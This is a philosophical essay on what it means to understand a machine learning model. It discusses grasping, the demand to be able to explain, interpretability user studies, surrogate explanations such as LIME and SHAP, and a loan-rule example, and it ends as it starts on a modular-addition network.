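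Grasp therefore varies with *accuracy*, or how reliably the person distinguishes instances from everything else, and with *scope*, or how wide a range of instances she can recognise. Imaginary instances count as well as real ones. Speed matters only where it affects accuracy or scope. Recognition need not involve the senses, since a person can recognise that 41 is prime.

Strevens holds that to grasp what something is, a person must be able to recognize it without help from other people. In the decades after the Second World War, physicists hired "scanners" to look through huge numbers of photographs from particle accelerators. A good scanner could reliably pick out the tracks of protons but might know almost nothing about protons. Strevens argues that her skill gives her little grasp of what a proton is, because she depends on physicists to prepare the photographs and wouldn't know how to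 make one. He does allow the use of instruments, so a person who could work out for herself how to use a microscope can use it to grasp what bacteria are.

Strevens had to revise the account because of another example. Suppose mathematicians call a prime number between 15 and 30 a "thrime". They tell a beginner that the thrimes are 17, 19, 23 and 29, but not what the word means. She can now recognise every thrime without error, but she hardly grasps what a thrime is. Strevens thinks this is because she uses the word to think about the property and the list to recognise it, and the two are almost unrelated. He concludes that recognition contributes to grasp only if the abilities that let a person recognise the property also let her think about it. The same condition explains why expertise in sexing chicks adds little to a worker's grasp of what a female chick is, because he could already think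 about female chicks before he learned to spot them.

This account strengthens the reply to Lipton, because people can often recognise things they can't describe. If the woman who watched the orrery could pick out, in a model of Earth and Jupiter, the moment when Jupiter would appear to reverse, she would show that she had grasped more than the movements of one planet. Strevens hasn't yet worked out the account for causal relations, but he expects grasping a causal structure to consist in being able to recognise it.

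### Rival accounts of grasping

Strevens disagrees with the many philosophers who think that grasping something also involves being able to use it. Alison Hills lists several abilities of this kind. A child who has just learned the definition of a prime number can check whether a number is prime and do almost nothing else with the idea. Strevens thinks she grasps it firmly, though she has a lot left to understand about primes. This is plausible for primes, which have a simple definition. But Strevens admits that recognising the properties scientists study usually depends on theories, so a person who can recognise electric charge in a wide range of cases can normally do other things with the idea too.

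Hu, in *Grasping a proposition*, explains grasping in terms of counterfactual reasoning, or reasoning about what would be true if things were different. He adapts a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows everything about the physics and biology of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Hu gives her a child, who lives in the same room and knows that ripe tomatoes are red only because Mary said so. Neither has seen red, but Mary can say whether a tomato would still look red to other people if it lacked the pigment lycopene, and the child can't. Hu concludes that Mary has a better grasp of the fact that ripe tomatoes are red.

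Strevens could accept this verdict, since Mary would know how to detect red things with an instrument that measures wavelengths. Hu believes grasping is a mental state that explains why a person can reason well about a proposition, whereas Strevens identifies grasping with an ability. Hu's view fits the worry that someone with a good memory could match a person who had grasped the matter. But Strevens can appeal to the scope of the ability, because memory wouldn't help with new cases, including imaginary ones.

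Other philosophers think grasping is a matter of conscious experience. Bourget, in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, observes that everyone knows that life is short but that most of us arguably don't fully grasp it. McSweeney, in *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, develops Strevens's earlier description of grasping as direct apprehension in this direction. She says that most people can't grasp how much larger the Sun is than Earth from the figures alone. They need to see or imagine a scale model and connect it with what the figures mean. She thinks the aim of grasping things in this sense can conflict with the aim of knowing their explanations, since physicists may need to explain the world in terms of a space with too many dimensions for anyone to imagine.

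If understanding required this kind of experience, large networks would be almost impossible to understand, because each layer may contain thousands of numbers and nobody can picture a space with thousands of dimensions. Hu objects that the requirement would also imply that the physicists who developed quantum mechanics had no good grasp of it. His objection seems right. McSweeney has identified something people want from an explanation, but an engineer can trace a fault in a network without being able to picture a thousand dimensions.

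### Grasping a concept inside a network

Interpretability researchers often look for concepts inside a network, meaning patterns of activity that respond to some feature of the input and that later layers use. The technician whose model mistakes buoys for swimmers may have found one. Suppose the units she switches off respond to anything small, pale and round that breaks a flat surface, and later layers use their activity to detect swimmers. The feature has no ordinary name and she has never managed to describe it, but when she sees it in a photograph, she expects the model to make a mistake.

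On the recognition account, her colleagues could test how well she grasps this feature without asking her to define it. They could show her new photographs and ask which will activate the units. Some should show things she has never seen the model label, such as an egg in a frying pan or a golf ball on a green. If she were right about harbours but wrong about eggs, she would be accurate within a narrow scope and would have only partly grasped the concept.

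She might also be recognising something else. Perhaps all the troublesome photographs came from one harbour camera that blurs them slightly, and she has learned to notice the blur. Strevens accepts that people can grasp a property indirectly, through a reliable sign of it, as dog owners do when they judge by a dog's looks. But he says a sign gives a firm grasp only if it would also be reliable in circumstances that haven't occurred. If her colleagues sharpened the photographs and she could no longer tell which ones would activate the units, she would have learned about the camera rather than the model.

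How she gets her evidence also matters. If a colleague runs the model and sends her folders of photographs that he has sorted by how strongly the units responded, she is in much the same position as the scanners. She would be better placed if she could record the units' activity herself. If she thought of the feature only as "group 41" and had memorised which photographs belonged to it, she would be like the beginner with her list of thrimes.

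But a technician who has learned to see the feature is in a better position than the worker who sexes chicks. The worker has an ordinary concept of a female chick in addition to his skill at recognising one. The technician has no other concept of the feature, so her ability to recognise it is also what lets her think about it at all, which is what Strevens's revised account requires. A person could therefore firmly grasp a network's concept that no one has yet put into words.

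Even so, the concept is only part of an explanation of the mistake. By switching the units off, the technician has learned that they make the model label buoys as swimmers, but she doesn't know what the later layers do with the units' activity. On the simple view, she has grasped a correct but shallow explanation, and so understands the mistake to some degree. A researcher who could follow the activity through each layer to the final label would understand the mistake much better, even if she too could only point at the photographs when asked what the units respond to.

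## The view that whoever understands must be able to explain

Some philosophers would hesitate to say that the technician understands the buoy mistake if all she can do is switch units off and point at photographs. Linda Zagzebski, whose view Grimm reports, connects understanding with being able to give reasons. People can know something without being able to give reasons for it, as the workers who sex chicks show, but it sounds wrong to say that someone understands the American Civil War if she can neither explain it nor describe how its parts depended on one another.

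The Civil War is a favourable example for Zagzebski because much of understanding a war is understanding decisions and motives that people already put into words. The requirement that whoever understands must be able to explain is less obviously right for things people learn about by handling them. Anyone who defends it in general has to say what being able to explain contributes to understanding.

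### Hills's six abilities

In "Understanding Why" (2016), Alison Hills argues that a person who understands why something is so has *cognitive control* over the reason for it. Someone might accept from a friend that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to people in great need, but have only a dim idea of how the two claims are connected. Her belief may be correct, but she lacks the cognitive control to draw further conclusions from it, such as whether she has the same reason to give to an opera house.

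Hills breaks cognitive control down into six abilities, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. To understand why the pneumonia model gives patients with asthma a low score, a doctor must be able to follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. If she hears only that patients with asthma in the records got more treatment and died less often, she must be able to conclude that the model will probably give such patients low scores. If she hears only about the low scores, she must be able to supply the reason. She must also be able to do both for similar cases. For instance, if the hospital had sent everyone with chest pain straight to intensive care, she should expect low scores for them too, and if she saw those scores first, she should be able to work out the reason for them.

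On the most straightforward reading, a person who lacks even one of the six abilities doesn't understand. But Hills allows that people can have the abilities to different degrees, and that understanding may sometimes require others as well. The technician could therefore meet the requirement to a small degree by saying "it's something about pale round things on water".

On Hills's account, understanding why something is so resembles knowing how to do something. This raises a difficulty for the requirement to explain, because people who know how to do something often can't say how they do it. Hills even suggests that moral understanding, if it is knowledge of facts at all, is knowledge in a practical form and "not necessarily" in a theoretical one. If understanding is a practical skill, we need a further reason to think that it always includes the ability to explain in words.

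### De Regt and Dieks on using a theory

De Regt and Dieks also define understanding by what people can do, but they require the ability to see what a theory implies without doing exact calculations. They call a theory *intelligible* to scientists who can do this.

One of their examples is the theory that a gas consists of molecules that press on the walls of their container by striking them. If you heat the gas, the molecules move faster and strike the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. A student could calculate the new pressure from the equation *PV* = *nRT*, where *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* the temperature and *R* a constant. But if she can't tell whether the pressure rises or falls without doing the calculation, the theory is not yet intelligible to her.

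A physicist could meet this requirement and still be hopeless at explaining gases to anyone. She might look at a sealed can on a fire and just see that it will burst. De Regt thinks scientists acquire such skills through practice and can't reduce them to rules. His and Dieks's account therefore supports the claim that people who understand a theory can use it, but not the claim that they can explain what they understand. It excludes the nurse with the sliders for a different reason, which is that she has no theory of the model. A researcher with a theory of how the network works would qualify if she could predict roughly, without running the model, what removing a group of units would do.

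Kelp objects to any account that makes understanding depend on manipulating ideas. He imagines a being who knows everything, and so presumably understands everything, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kelp's opponents can simply deny that knowing everything means understanding everything. An easier reply is that people can have abilities they aren't using, as a sleeping doctor can still explain asthma. If Kelp's being could draw inferences but never does, it is not a counterexample to Hills's account.

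### The argument and three test cases

The stricter view rests on an argument with two premises:

1. If someone understands why a thing is so, she can treat the reason for it as the reason, and doesn't just believe that it is.
2. If someone can treat a reason in this way, she can explain in her own words how it accounts for the thing.

It follows that anyone who understands why something is so can explain it. The first premise is plausible, and the technician seems to satisfy it when she predicts what the model will do with a new photograph. The argument therefore depends on the second premise.

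One could defend the second premise by arguing that treating something as a reason involves asking whether it really is the reason. A person who merely reacts correctly can't question her reactions, and people usually examine a reason by putting it into words. But the technician can wonder whether she is responding to the shape or to a blur from the camera, and sharpen the photographs to find out. She can do this by thinking "is it *that*, or is it the camera?", even if she can't describe what "that" is.

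Hills has good reason to insist on a person's *own* words, because people can recite explanations they don't understand. In *EMU Defended*, Khalifa discusses an example from Mark Newman. A woman has learned by rote that a plane can fly because of the difference in air pressure between the top and bottom of its wing. When someone asks her how a hang-glider stays up, she stares blankly. Newman thinks she knows the explanation but doesn't understand it.

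But this woman also can't draw the right conclusions about similar cases, so the rest of Hills's list would exclude her even without the requirement about words. That requirement makes a difference only for people who can draw the right conclusions but can't say why, and whether they understand is the point in dispute.

Khalifa thinks we don't need special abilities to account for Newman's example. A person who can see how a hang-glider flies knows an additional explanation, and probably also knows more about how air pressure holds up a wing. In his view, the more a person can explain, the more she understands. This can't be the whole answer, because the woman could also learn the explanation for hang-gliders by rote and still be unable to answer a question about kites. Khalifa adds that knowing an explanation already takes reliable abilities, including telling correct explanations from incorrect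 ones. If the woman would have accepted any other explanation of wings just as readily, he can say that she doesn't know this one.

The expert who teaches badly is a less serious problem for Hills. Like Jon, the neuroscience teacher, she may baffle her students even when she gives a correct account in her own words, but Hills doesn't require her students to understand it.

A researcher who can hardly explain anything is more of a problem for this view. She loses her thread and contradicts herself at the blackboard, yet she spots every mistake in a fluent colleague's account and knows how to repair the network when he doesn't. Hills could say that she has five of the abilities to a high degree and the sixth to a low one. But then a course in public speaking would improve her understanding of the network, which seems odd.

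The researcher who had a stroke is an even harder case. If the stroke affected only the muscles she needs for speaking and writing, she can still explain the mechanism to herself in words, so she has kept the ability to explain it and lost only the means of telling others. But if the stroke damaged her command of language, so that she can't form a sentence even silently, she can still put drawings of the network's parts in the order in which they operate, and choose the right unit to switch off to correct an error. It is hard to believe that the stroke ended her understanding of the mechanism.

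Someone who holds the stricter view could count arranging the drawings as explaining, but then the technician may also be explaining when she shows a colleague that the buoy mistake stops once the units are off. If neither is explaining, the requirement wrongly excludes the researcher. An intermediate position requires a person to represent the mechanism in some form, with something standing for each of its parts. The drawings do this, but the technician's demonstration doesn't. This seems a reasonable standard for a good understanding of a mechanism, though it no longer has much to do with words.

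### Explaining as evidence of understanding

The claim that explaining is *part* of understanding is easy to confuse with the claim that it is good *evidence* of understanding. A high temperature is good evidence of an infection, but it isn't part of the infection, and some infected people never have one. Strevens holds that the ability to construct an explanation is good evidence of understanding but not part of it, and the same could be true of the ability to state one.

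Being able to explain something is evidence of understanding it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often people who understand the thing can explain it and how often people who don't understand it can. Suppose that 100 engineers work with a model and 50 of them understand why it makes a certain mistake. Of those 50, 40 can explain the mistake correctly. Five of the 50 who don't understand it can too, because they have memorised what someone told them. The chance that an engineer understands the mistake is then 40 in 45, or about 89%, if she can explain it correctly, and 10 in 55, or about 18%, if she can't.

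Now suppose that engineers learn about this model mostly by working with it, so that only 20 of the 50 who understand the mistake can explain it. A correct explanation is still good evidence of understanding, since 20 of the 25 engineers who can give one understand. But 30 of the 75 who can't give one (40%) also understand, so an engineer's failure to explain is now only weak evidence that she doesn't understand. To find out which situation you are in, you would need a test of understanding that doesn't require an explanation.

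People who try to explain something and fail often say "I thought I understood it", not "I understand it but can't explain it". This doesn't necessarily support the stronger claim, because they may be treating the failure as evidence that they didn't understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a student who thought she understood a subject until she saw her grade. She treats the grade as evidence that she was wrong, but nobody thinks that good grades are part of understanding.

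### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists have studied this reaction in experiments. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people think they understand how things work in far more detail than they do, and called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Their participants rated their own understanding of devices and natural phenomena on a seven-point scale, then rated it again at points while they wrote explanations, answered questions that tested their understanding and read an expert's account. People consistently lowered their ratings after trying to explain the thing or apply what they knew, according to *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021). Later researchers found the same effect for social and political subjects, such as voting. It is weaker for facts (the names of capital cities), procedures (how to bake something) and the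 plots of films.

Rozenblit and Keil proposed several reasons why people overestimate their understanding. People who can name the visible parts of a device tend to assume they know how the parts work. For example, many people believe they understand how a helicopter gets off the ground, but would struggle to explain more than that the blades turn. People also overestimate how well they remember what they have seen. And they have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't tell whether they have one as easily as they can tell whether they know the capital of Peru.

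Another proposed cause is that most people have little practice explaining complicated things. If someone explains a bicycle badly because she has never had to explain one, her failure shows less about her understanding of bicycles than it first appears to.

The experiments give good reason to distrust people's confidence that they understand something, which fits de Regt's view that feeling that you understand is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. But they don't show that people who can't explain a thing never understand it. Participants rated how well they *thought* they understood, and their ratings fell because they had expected to explain better than they could. The nurse with the sliders might not lower her rating, since she never thought she could explain the model.

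### Studies of people who use interpretability tools

Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people trying to understand a machine learning model from explanations of its outputs. The participants imagined lending money through a website where a model estimated each borrower's chance of missing a payment. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It had 100 trees and used only seven facts about each borrower.

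A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests at a time and coloured each fact about a borrower according to its effect on her estimated risk. The researchers calculated these effects with SHAP, a widely used method that starts from an average risk, here 32%, and divides the difference between that average and the borrower's estimate among the facts about her. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. If her other details had added 15 points in total, her estimate would have been 40%. The colours make each estimate easy to read, but the same fact can have a different effect for another borrower because the facts interact inside the model.

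The researchers ran the study with 40 people, mostly students, whom they supervised by video, and with 107 people who took part online by themselves. Everyone explored the coloured spreadsheet, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model made its predictions, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw how many answers were right. The online group had first seen the estimates with no explanations. After each step, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that they thought they knew which facts mattered more than others. The average ratings were:

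| Rating after | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the estimates alone | (no such step) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an explanation clearly lowered the supervised group's ratings of their own understanding, with 19 participants giving themselves a lower score. Only 27 of the 107 online participants did so, and the drop was too small to be statistically significant. Seeing their results did lower the online group's confidence. The supervised participants spent about 11 minutes writing on average and the online participants less than seven, so people may need to put real effort into an explanation before they notice what they don't know.

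Both groups had overrated themselves. The supervised participants answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, and the online participants 2.66. Guessing would have given them about 1.9, since six of the questions had five possible answers and two had three. Yet the online group's confidence barely fell until they learned their scores, even though they had already written their explanations and answered the questions. People are evidently poor judges of their own explanations, so anyone who uses explanations as evidence of understanding should have someone else mark them.

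Training in machine learning doesn't remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists who used SHAP and another tool, which fits *generalised additive models*. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, and each contribution can be shown as a graph. The researchers interviewed six people about common problems in building models, then observed 11 others and surveyed 197 to see whether the tools helped them notice such problems. Jude's (2020) summary of the study, also titled *Interpreting Interpretability*, reports that the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. Few of them could accurately describe what the graphs showed. Chromik and colleagues add that the data scientists took the graphs at face value and failed to use them effectively to find faults in the data or the model.

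These data scientists had explanations and still missed what was wrong, so the study better illustrates the difference between having an explanation and grasping it than it does understanding without being able to explain. The study is also several years old, and its models were far simpler than today's large networks. More recently, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that novices used interpretability methods out of curiosity, while experts cared more about efficiency and were more cautious. The experts may have learned from experience that a convincing graph can mislead, but someone can be cautious about a tool without understanding the model.

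None of this work settles whether someone like the nurse understands her model. Most of the people in Chromik's study couldn't predict the model's estimates well either, so Lipton and Strevens would agree with Hills that they understood little. To learn how much a failure to explain should count against someone, researchers would have to test how many people who are good at predicting or repairing a model can also explain it. If nearly all of them could, an engineer who can't explain her model probably doesn't understand it. If only half could, her employer would learn more about her understanding by testing whether she can fix a broken model.

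## Whether a simplified account of a model can give understanding of it

An engineer who can repair a model but can't explain it may understand more than she can say. People who rely on simplified accounts, by contrast, can often explain in a sentence or two how a model reaches its decisions, but their explanation isn't strictly true. Such an account usually comes from a *surrogate*, a simpler model built to approximate a complex one and help explain it.

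### How surrogates work

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) describes LIME, a popular method that builds a surrogate for a single decision. Suppose a model has refused someone a loan. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, for example with a higher salary or a smaller debt, and runs the model on each. It then fits the surrogate, a weighted sum of the entries, as closely as possible to the model's outputs. Copies closer to the real application count for more, because the surrogate only has to be accurate for similar applicants. The applicant or the bank then sees a chart of the weights. With a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of changing entries, and the user sees only the patches that mattered.

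A surrogate can teach people something true about a model even though it works nothing like the model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied their surrogate method, LIME, to a model that was good at telling wolves from huskies, and found that the model was responding to snow in the background. A developer who learned this could predict that the model would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. She could then replace the snow with grass and check whether the label changed.

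LIME's surrogates are *local*: each approximates the model only for inputs similar to a particular one, so it can mislead anyone who applies it more widely. A rejected applicant with nine existing loans might be told that the number of loans hardly matters, because the model would also reject him if he had eight or ten. But it might have approved him if he had none. A *global* surrogate approximates the model for every input. It is often a short list of rules or a small decision tree, and people can easily think of it as the way the model works.

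### A rule that matches 950 decisions out of 1,000

In an invented example, a bank uses a neural network to estimate whether applicants will repay a loan, and approves or refuses them accordingly. An analyst builds a global surrogate that gives an applicant 3 points for every £1,000 of annual income, subtracts 1 point for every £1,000 of debt, and approves anyone with at least 60 points. She finds that it agrees with the network on 950 of 1,000 past applications, and tells a loan officer that the rule is 95% accurate.

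An employee who earns £24,000 and owes £18,000 has 72 − 18 = 54 points, and the network refuses him. The officer tells him that he would have got the loan if he had earned £2,000 more or owed £6,000 less. He finds this clear and useful. The officer says the same to a self-employed decorator with the same income and debt, but this time the officer is wrong. For self-employed people, the network's decision depends mostly on how long they have been in business, and paying off the debt wouldn't help the decorator.

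The analyst would have seen the problem if she had separated the two groups:

| Applicants | Number | Rule matches network | Rule differs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 940 | 932 | 8 | 99% |
| Self-employed | 60 | 18 | 42 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

For the 60 self-employed applicants, the rule matches the network's decision in only 18 cases, which is worse than tossing a coin. The officer is probably wrong about the reasons for many of those 18 too, since the network may have refused them for being new in business and not for their debts. So she may misunderstand all 60 decisions. She is unlikely to discover this by checking a few cases, because a random sample of 20 applications would contain only one disagreement on average, as she would expect from a rule described as "95% accurate".

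The 99% match doesn't prove that the officer understands even the decisions about employees. Suppose employees with high incomes nearly always have long credit histories, and the network uses the history and ignores the income. The rule would still match nearly all of the network's past decisions, but an extra £2,000 of income wouldn't change any of them. To check for this, the bank would have to raise the income on some applications, leave everything else the same, and run the network on them. If the decisions change as the rule predicts, the officer knows something about what produces them, and she can correctly say what would have happened if an employee's finances had been different.

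### Páez: understanding as the aim when true explanations are out of reach

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argued in 2019 that researchers should stop looking for explanations of opaque models, as philosophers of science use the word. Such an explanation has to be true, and Páez thinks nobody can get the information needed to truly explain a deep network's decisions. The weights and training data are not enough, because nobody can trace the network's successes and failures to particular paths through its layers. He also points out that training involves random choices. But people can still follow what the finished network does with an input, so the main obstacle seems to be the network's size, and how far researchers can overcome that is an open question.

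Páez proposes that researchers instead aim for objectual understanding, an understanding of the model as a whole, and use surrogates to get it. He compares surrogates to other useful misrepresentations. An underground railway map distorts the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, but it has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges. An engineer can use Newton's physics, which is strictly false, to work out why a bridge collapsed. Páez takes this to show that even understanding-why doesn't always require a literally true account.

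He imposes three conditions on a surrogate:

- It must fit the original closely enough.
- Its users must have enough information about its limits, including where it is reliable and where it breaks down.
- The people it is meant for must be able to understand it with the knowledge and time they have.

The analyst's rule does well on the last condition and, for employees, fairly well on the first. It fails the second, because "95% accurate" doesn't tell the officer which 5% of cases the rule gets wrong. The officer can't see from the rule that it doesn't apply to decorators, whereas a passenger can see that an underground map is a diagram.

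Páez and Peter Lipton both think that people can understand something without an explanation, and Páez cites Lipton's orrery with approval. But Lipton has in mind someone like the woman in the planetarium, who has learned something true that she may be unable to state, while Páez has in mind the user of a surrogate, who can state an account that isn't quite true. Páez would also credit the nurse who learned about the pneumonia model by moving sliders with less understanding than Lipton would. He thinks that people who only change inputs and watch outputs arrive at weak generalisations, and that real reasoning about what would have happened depends on knowing how the model works. He calls their understanding *functional*, and warns that it gives them little reason to trust the model once new cases stop resembling the old ones.

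This is a problem for Páez's own proposal. The analyst fitted her rule to the network's inputs and outputs, so it contains no more information about the hidden layers than the nurse had. Páez says that methods like LIME give only functional understanding for this reason, but many of the surrogates he recommends are built in much the same way. A written rule is easier to check than a nurse's feel for a model, but it still only summarises the model's behaviour and doesn't give knowledge of the mechanism that produces it.

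### Fleisher: surrogates as idealised scientific models

Fleisher defends surrogates against critics who think they only rationalise a model's decisions. Babic and colleagues, whom he quotes, say that such methods leave people with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher reconstructs their argument as follows:

1. A surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the original model.
2. It doesn't always give the same answers either.
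3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't give a significant degree of understanding.
4. So surrogates don't give a significant degree of understanding.

He accepts the first two premises. A surrogate that was easy to understand and always right about the original would make the original unnecessary, because the bank could use the surrogate to decide on loans. He rejects the third premise because scientists learn a great deal from *idealised* models, which deliberately misrepresent their subjects. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. The more complicated van der Waals equation corrects for this and is accurate in more conditions, but students who learn the simpler law still understand something about gases.

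Fleisher's argument is about understanding-why. He holds that a person has this understanding if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. He describes three benefits of idealisation, which he also treats as signs that a falsehood is an idealisation rather than a mistake.

The first benefit is *simplification*. This is weak evidence by itself, as Fleisher concedes, because anyone can invent a simple account that is completely wrong. The second is *flagging*, which means giving something an obviously false value, such as zero, to show that it makes no important difference. The gas law treats the attraction between molecules this way, and LIME does the same when it greys out most of a photograph. The third is *focus*, which means leaving out things that do make a difference to bring out a pattern that people care about.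 Biologists who study why vampire bats share blood sometimes assume that the population is infinite and that the bats reproduce asexually. Both assumptions are plainly false, but they make it easier to see how sharing benefits bats in the long run. LIME similarly ignores large changes to an application because applicants can more easily make small ones.

Fleisher also requires a simplified account to meet the usual standards for a scientific model, including fitting the evidence and making useful predictions. These standards matter most for the loan rule, which simplifies the network and focuses on two things applicants can change, but is wrong about most self-employed people. The rule would qualify as an idealisation of how the network treats employees, but it is a mistake when applied to the decorator.

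The comparison with science seems weakest on flagging. Fleisher says that a competent user will see at once that the false value can't be literally true. A physicist knows that molecules attract one another, so the gas law doesn't mislead her. The loan officer has no such knowledge of the network. When she sees that the rule gives no weight to years in business, she will reasonably but falsely conclude that the network ignores them, even if the analyst who set the weight to zero meant it as an idealisation.

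Surrogates have an advantage over scientific models in another respect. Fleisher says that we can understand the evolution of bats only through our models of it, and that we should judge surrogates by the same standards as those models. But a biologist can't rerun the evolution of bats with one thing changed, whereas the bank can run its network on as many imaginary applicants as it likes. When nobody knows where a surrogate breaks down, it is often because nobody has compared it closely enough with the original model.

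Fleisher claims only that surrogates face no objection in principle. He admits that in practice LIME and SHAP, the method behind the coloured spreadsheet in Chromik's study, sometimes give different results for which features mattered most to the same decision. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) also defends approximate explanations but reports a more worrying result: Bilodeau and colleagues proved that widely used methods of this kind can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Oh answers that approximations are acceptable if the people who use them acknowledge their limits and test them against evidence, which is close to what Páez requires.

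### Some understanding without a correct explanation

Beisbart and Räz present the problem as a dilemma. A completely true account of a large network would be too complicated for anyone to use, and an account simple enough to use would be false. As a way out, they suggest requiring explanations, but not understanding, to be true. People would then have to wait for a real explanation of deep networks, and may never get one, but simplified accounts could give them a moderate degree of understanding in the meantime. They wouldn't have to believe anything false, because, as Beisbart and Räz note, citing Jonathan Kvanvig, a researcher can use a false account while being aware of how it is wrong.

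Not everyone can accept this solution. Strevens holds that understanding why something happened requires a correct explanation, so he could accept a surrogate that leaves out only things that make no difference to the outcome. The loan rule leaves out the applicant's telephone number, which never affects the decision, and years in business, which affects it only for applicants who aren't employees. On his view, the officer may understand why the network refused the employee, but not why it refused the decorator.

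Strevens's verdict concerns single decisions. The officer might still understand the network as a whole to some degree, and Dellsén describes what this would involve in *Beyond Explanation*. He argues that a person understands a phenomenon if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive representation of what depends on what, which he calls a dependency model. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better she understands the phenomenon. Like Kelp, he thinks the threshold for understanding depends on the context.

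On this account a person can increase her understanding without learning an explanation of anything, because a good representation of what depends on what also includes what doesn't. Suppose the officer learns that the network doesn't use an applicant's postcode. This doesn't explain why it refused anyone, but she now knows more about how the network works, and she can dismiss the suspicion that it turns people down because of where they live.

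Accuracy and comprehensiveness can conflict, and Dellsén thinks this helps explain why idealisation is sometimes worthwhile. A person may gain more from a representation that covers a lot and is slightly wrong than from one that is exactly right about very little. The officer could apply her rule to all 1,000 applicants and be right about 95% of the decisions, or only to the 940 employees and be right about 99%. Dellsén gives no formula for weighing accuracy against comprehensiveness, but the restricted rule seems clearly better here, because extending it to the self-employed would add 18 correct predictions, possibly for the wrong reasons, and 42 incorrect ones.

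If Dellsén is right, someone can understand a model to some degree without having an explanation of it, and therefore without being able to give one. His account still ties understanding closely to explanation, because explanations normally consist of facts about what depends on what. The officer who knows about postcodes knows one such fact, but she would need to know many more before most people would say she understood the network.

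### Understanding the model and understanding the world

The officer might also take her rule to show why people fail to repay loans. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this doesn't follow, however good the network and the explanation are. Scientists often train a network to predict a phenomenon, explain the network, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. To justify this, they check that the network is *reliable*, meaning that its predictions match what happens, and that the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes what the network does. Neither check tests whether the network works the way the phenomenon does.

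A perfectly faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would include the fact that asthma lowers a patient's score, but asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. To find the mistake, someone had to know how the hospital had treated its patients. More accurate predictions about those patients wouldn't have revealed it, and neither would a more detailed account of the model's calculations.

Oh and Jin distinguish two readings of what scientists can conclude from the explanation. On the strong reading, it shows how the phenomenon actually works, for example that debt makes people default. They reject this reading unless there is further evidence. On the weak reading, the explanation shows only how the phenomenon might work, or gives some objectual understanding of it. The bank could then treat the effect of debt as a hypothesis to investigate, since losing a job might cause both the debt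 and the default. Oh and Jin think the weak reading is defensible, but that it too needs outside support, such as established theory or an experiment.

Both readings concern the phenomenon, not the network, so the argument doesn't show that surrogates fail to give understanding of models. This fits Boge's claim in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that a scientist who understands an explanatory model well may gain a modest understanding of the network from it, but not necessarily any understanding of the phenomenon.

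A surrogate such as the loan rule could nevertheless match the network's decisions about employees and be wrong about what produces them, just as the network could match borrowers' behaviour and be wrong about its causes. The bank can do more about the first problem, because it can change one entry in an application much more easily than one thing about a borrower's life.

### A feeling of understanding

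Babic and colleagues argue that surrogates give people the impression that they understand a model better than they do. Páez recommends surrogates but admits that they can give this false assurance. More generally, Beisbart and Räz warn that hindsight and overconfidence strongly influence people's sense of having understood something. In Chromik's study, for example, participants overrated their understanding of a model after seeing explanations of its outputs.

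The charge seems fair against the loan officer but not against surrogates in general. Suppose a second officer learns the same rule from an analyst who has checked it on altered applications and warns her not to use it for the self-employed. Both officers would explain the network's refusal of the employee in the same way. When the decorator asks why it refused him, the first officer confidently tells him to pay off his debts, and the second says she doesn't know. Although the first officer can offer more explanations, the second understands the network better, because she believes fewer false things about it and knows when the rule doesn't apply.

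## A small network whose stated explanation can be checked

The bank can compare the loan rule with its network's decisions, but not with a true account of how the network makes them, because nobody has one. Researchers have come much closer to such an account for small networks that add whole numbers *modulo p*, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by *p*. Hours on a clock add the same way. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, and dividing 14 by 12 leaves 2.

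In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add pairs of numbers modulo *p* = 113. The network was a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the kind of network behind today's chatbots, and it was trained on only 30% of the possible pairs. It memorised those first. Much later it began to get nearly all the others right, so it must have learned some general method. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, so anyone can check the network's answer to every one. The researchers claimed to have fully reverse-engineered the method from the network's weights.

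### Adding by turning

The method treats each number as an angle. On a clock face each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. Ignoring the full turn is equivalent to subtracting 12 from 14.

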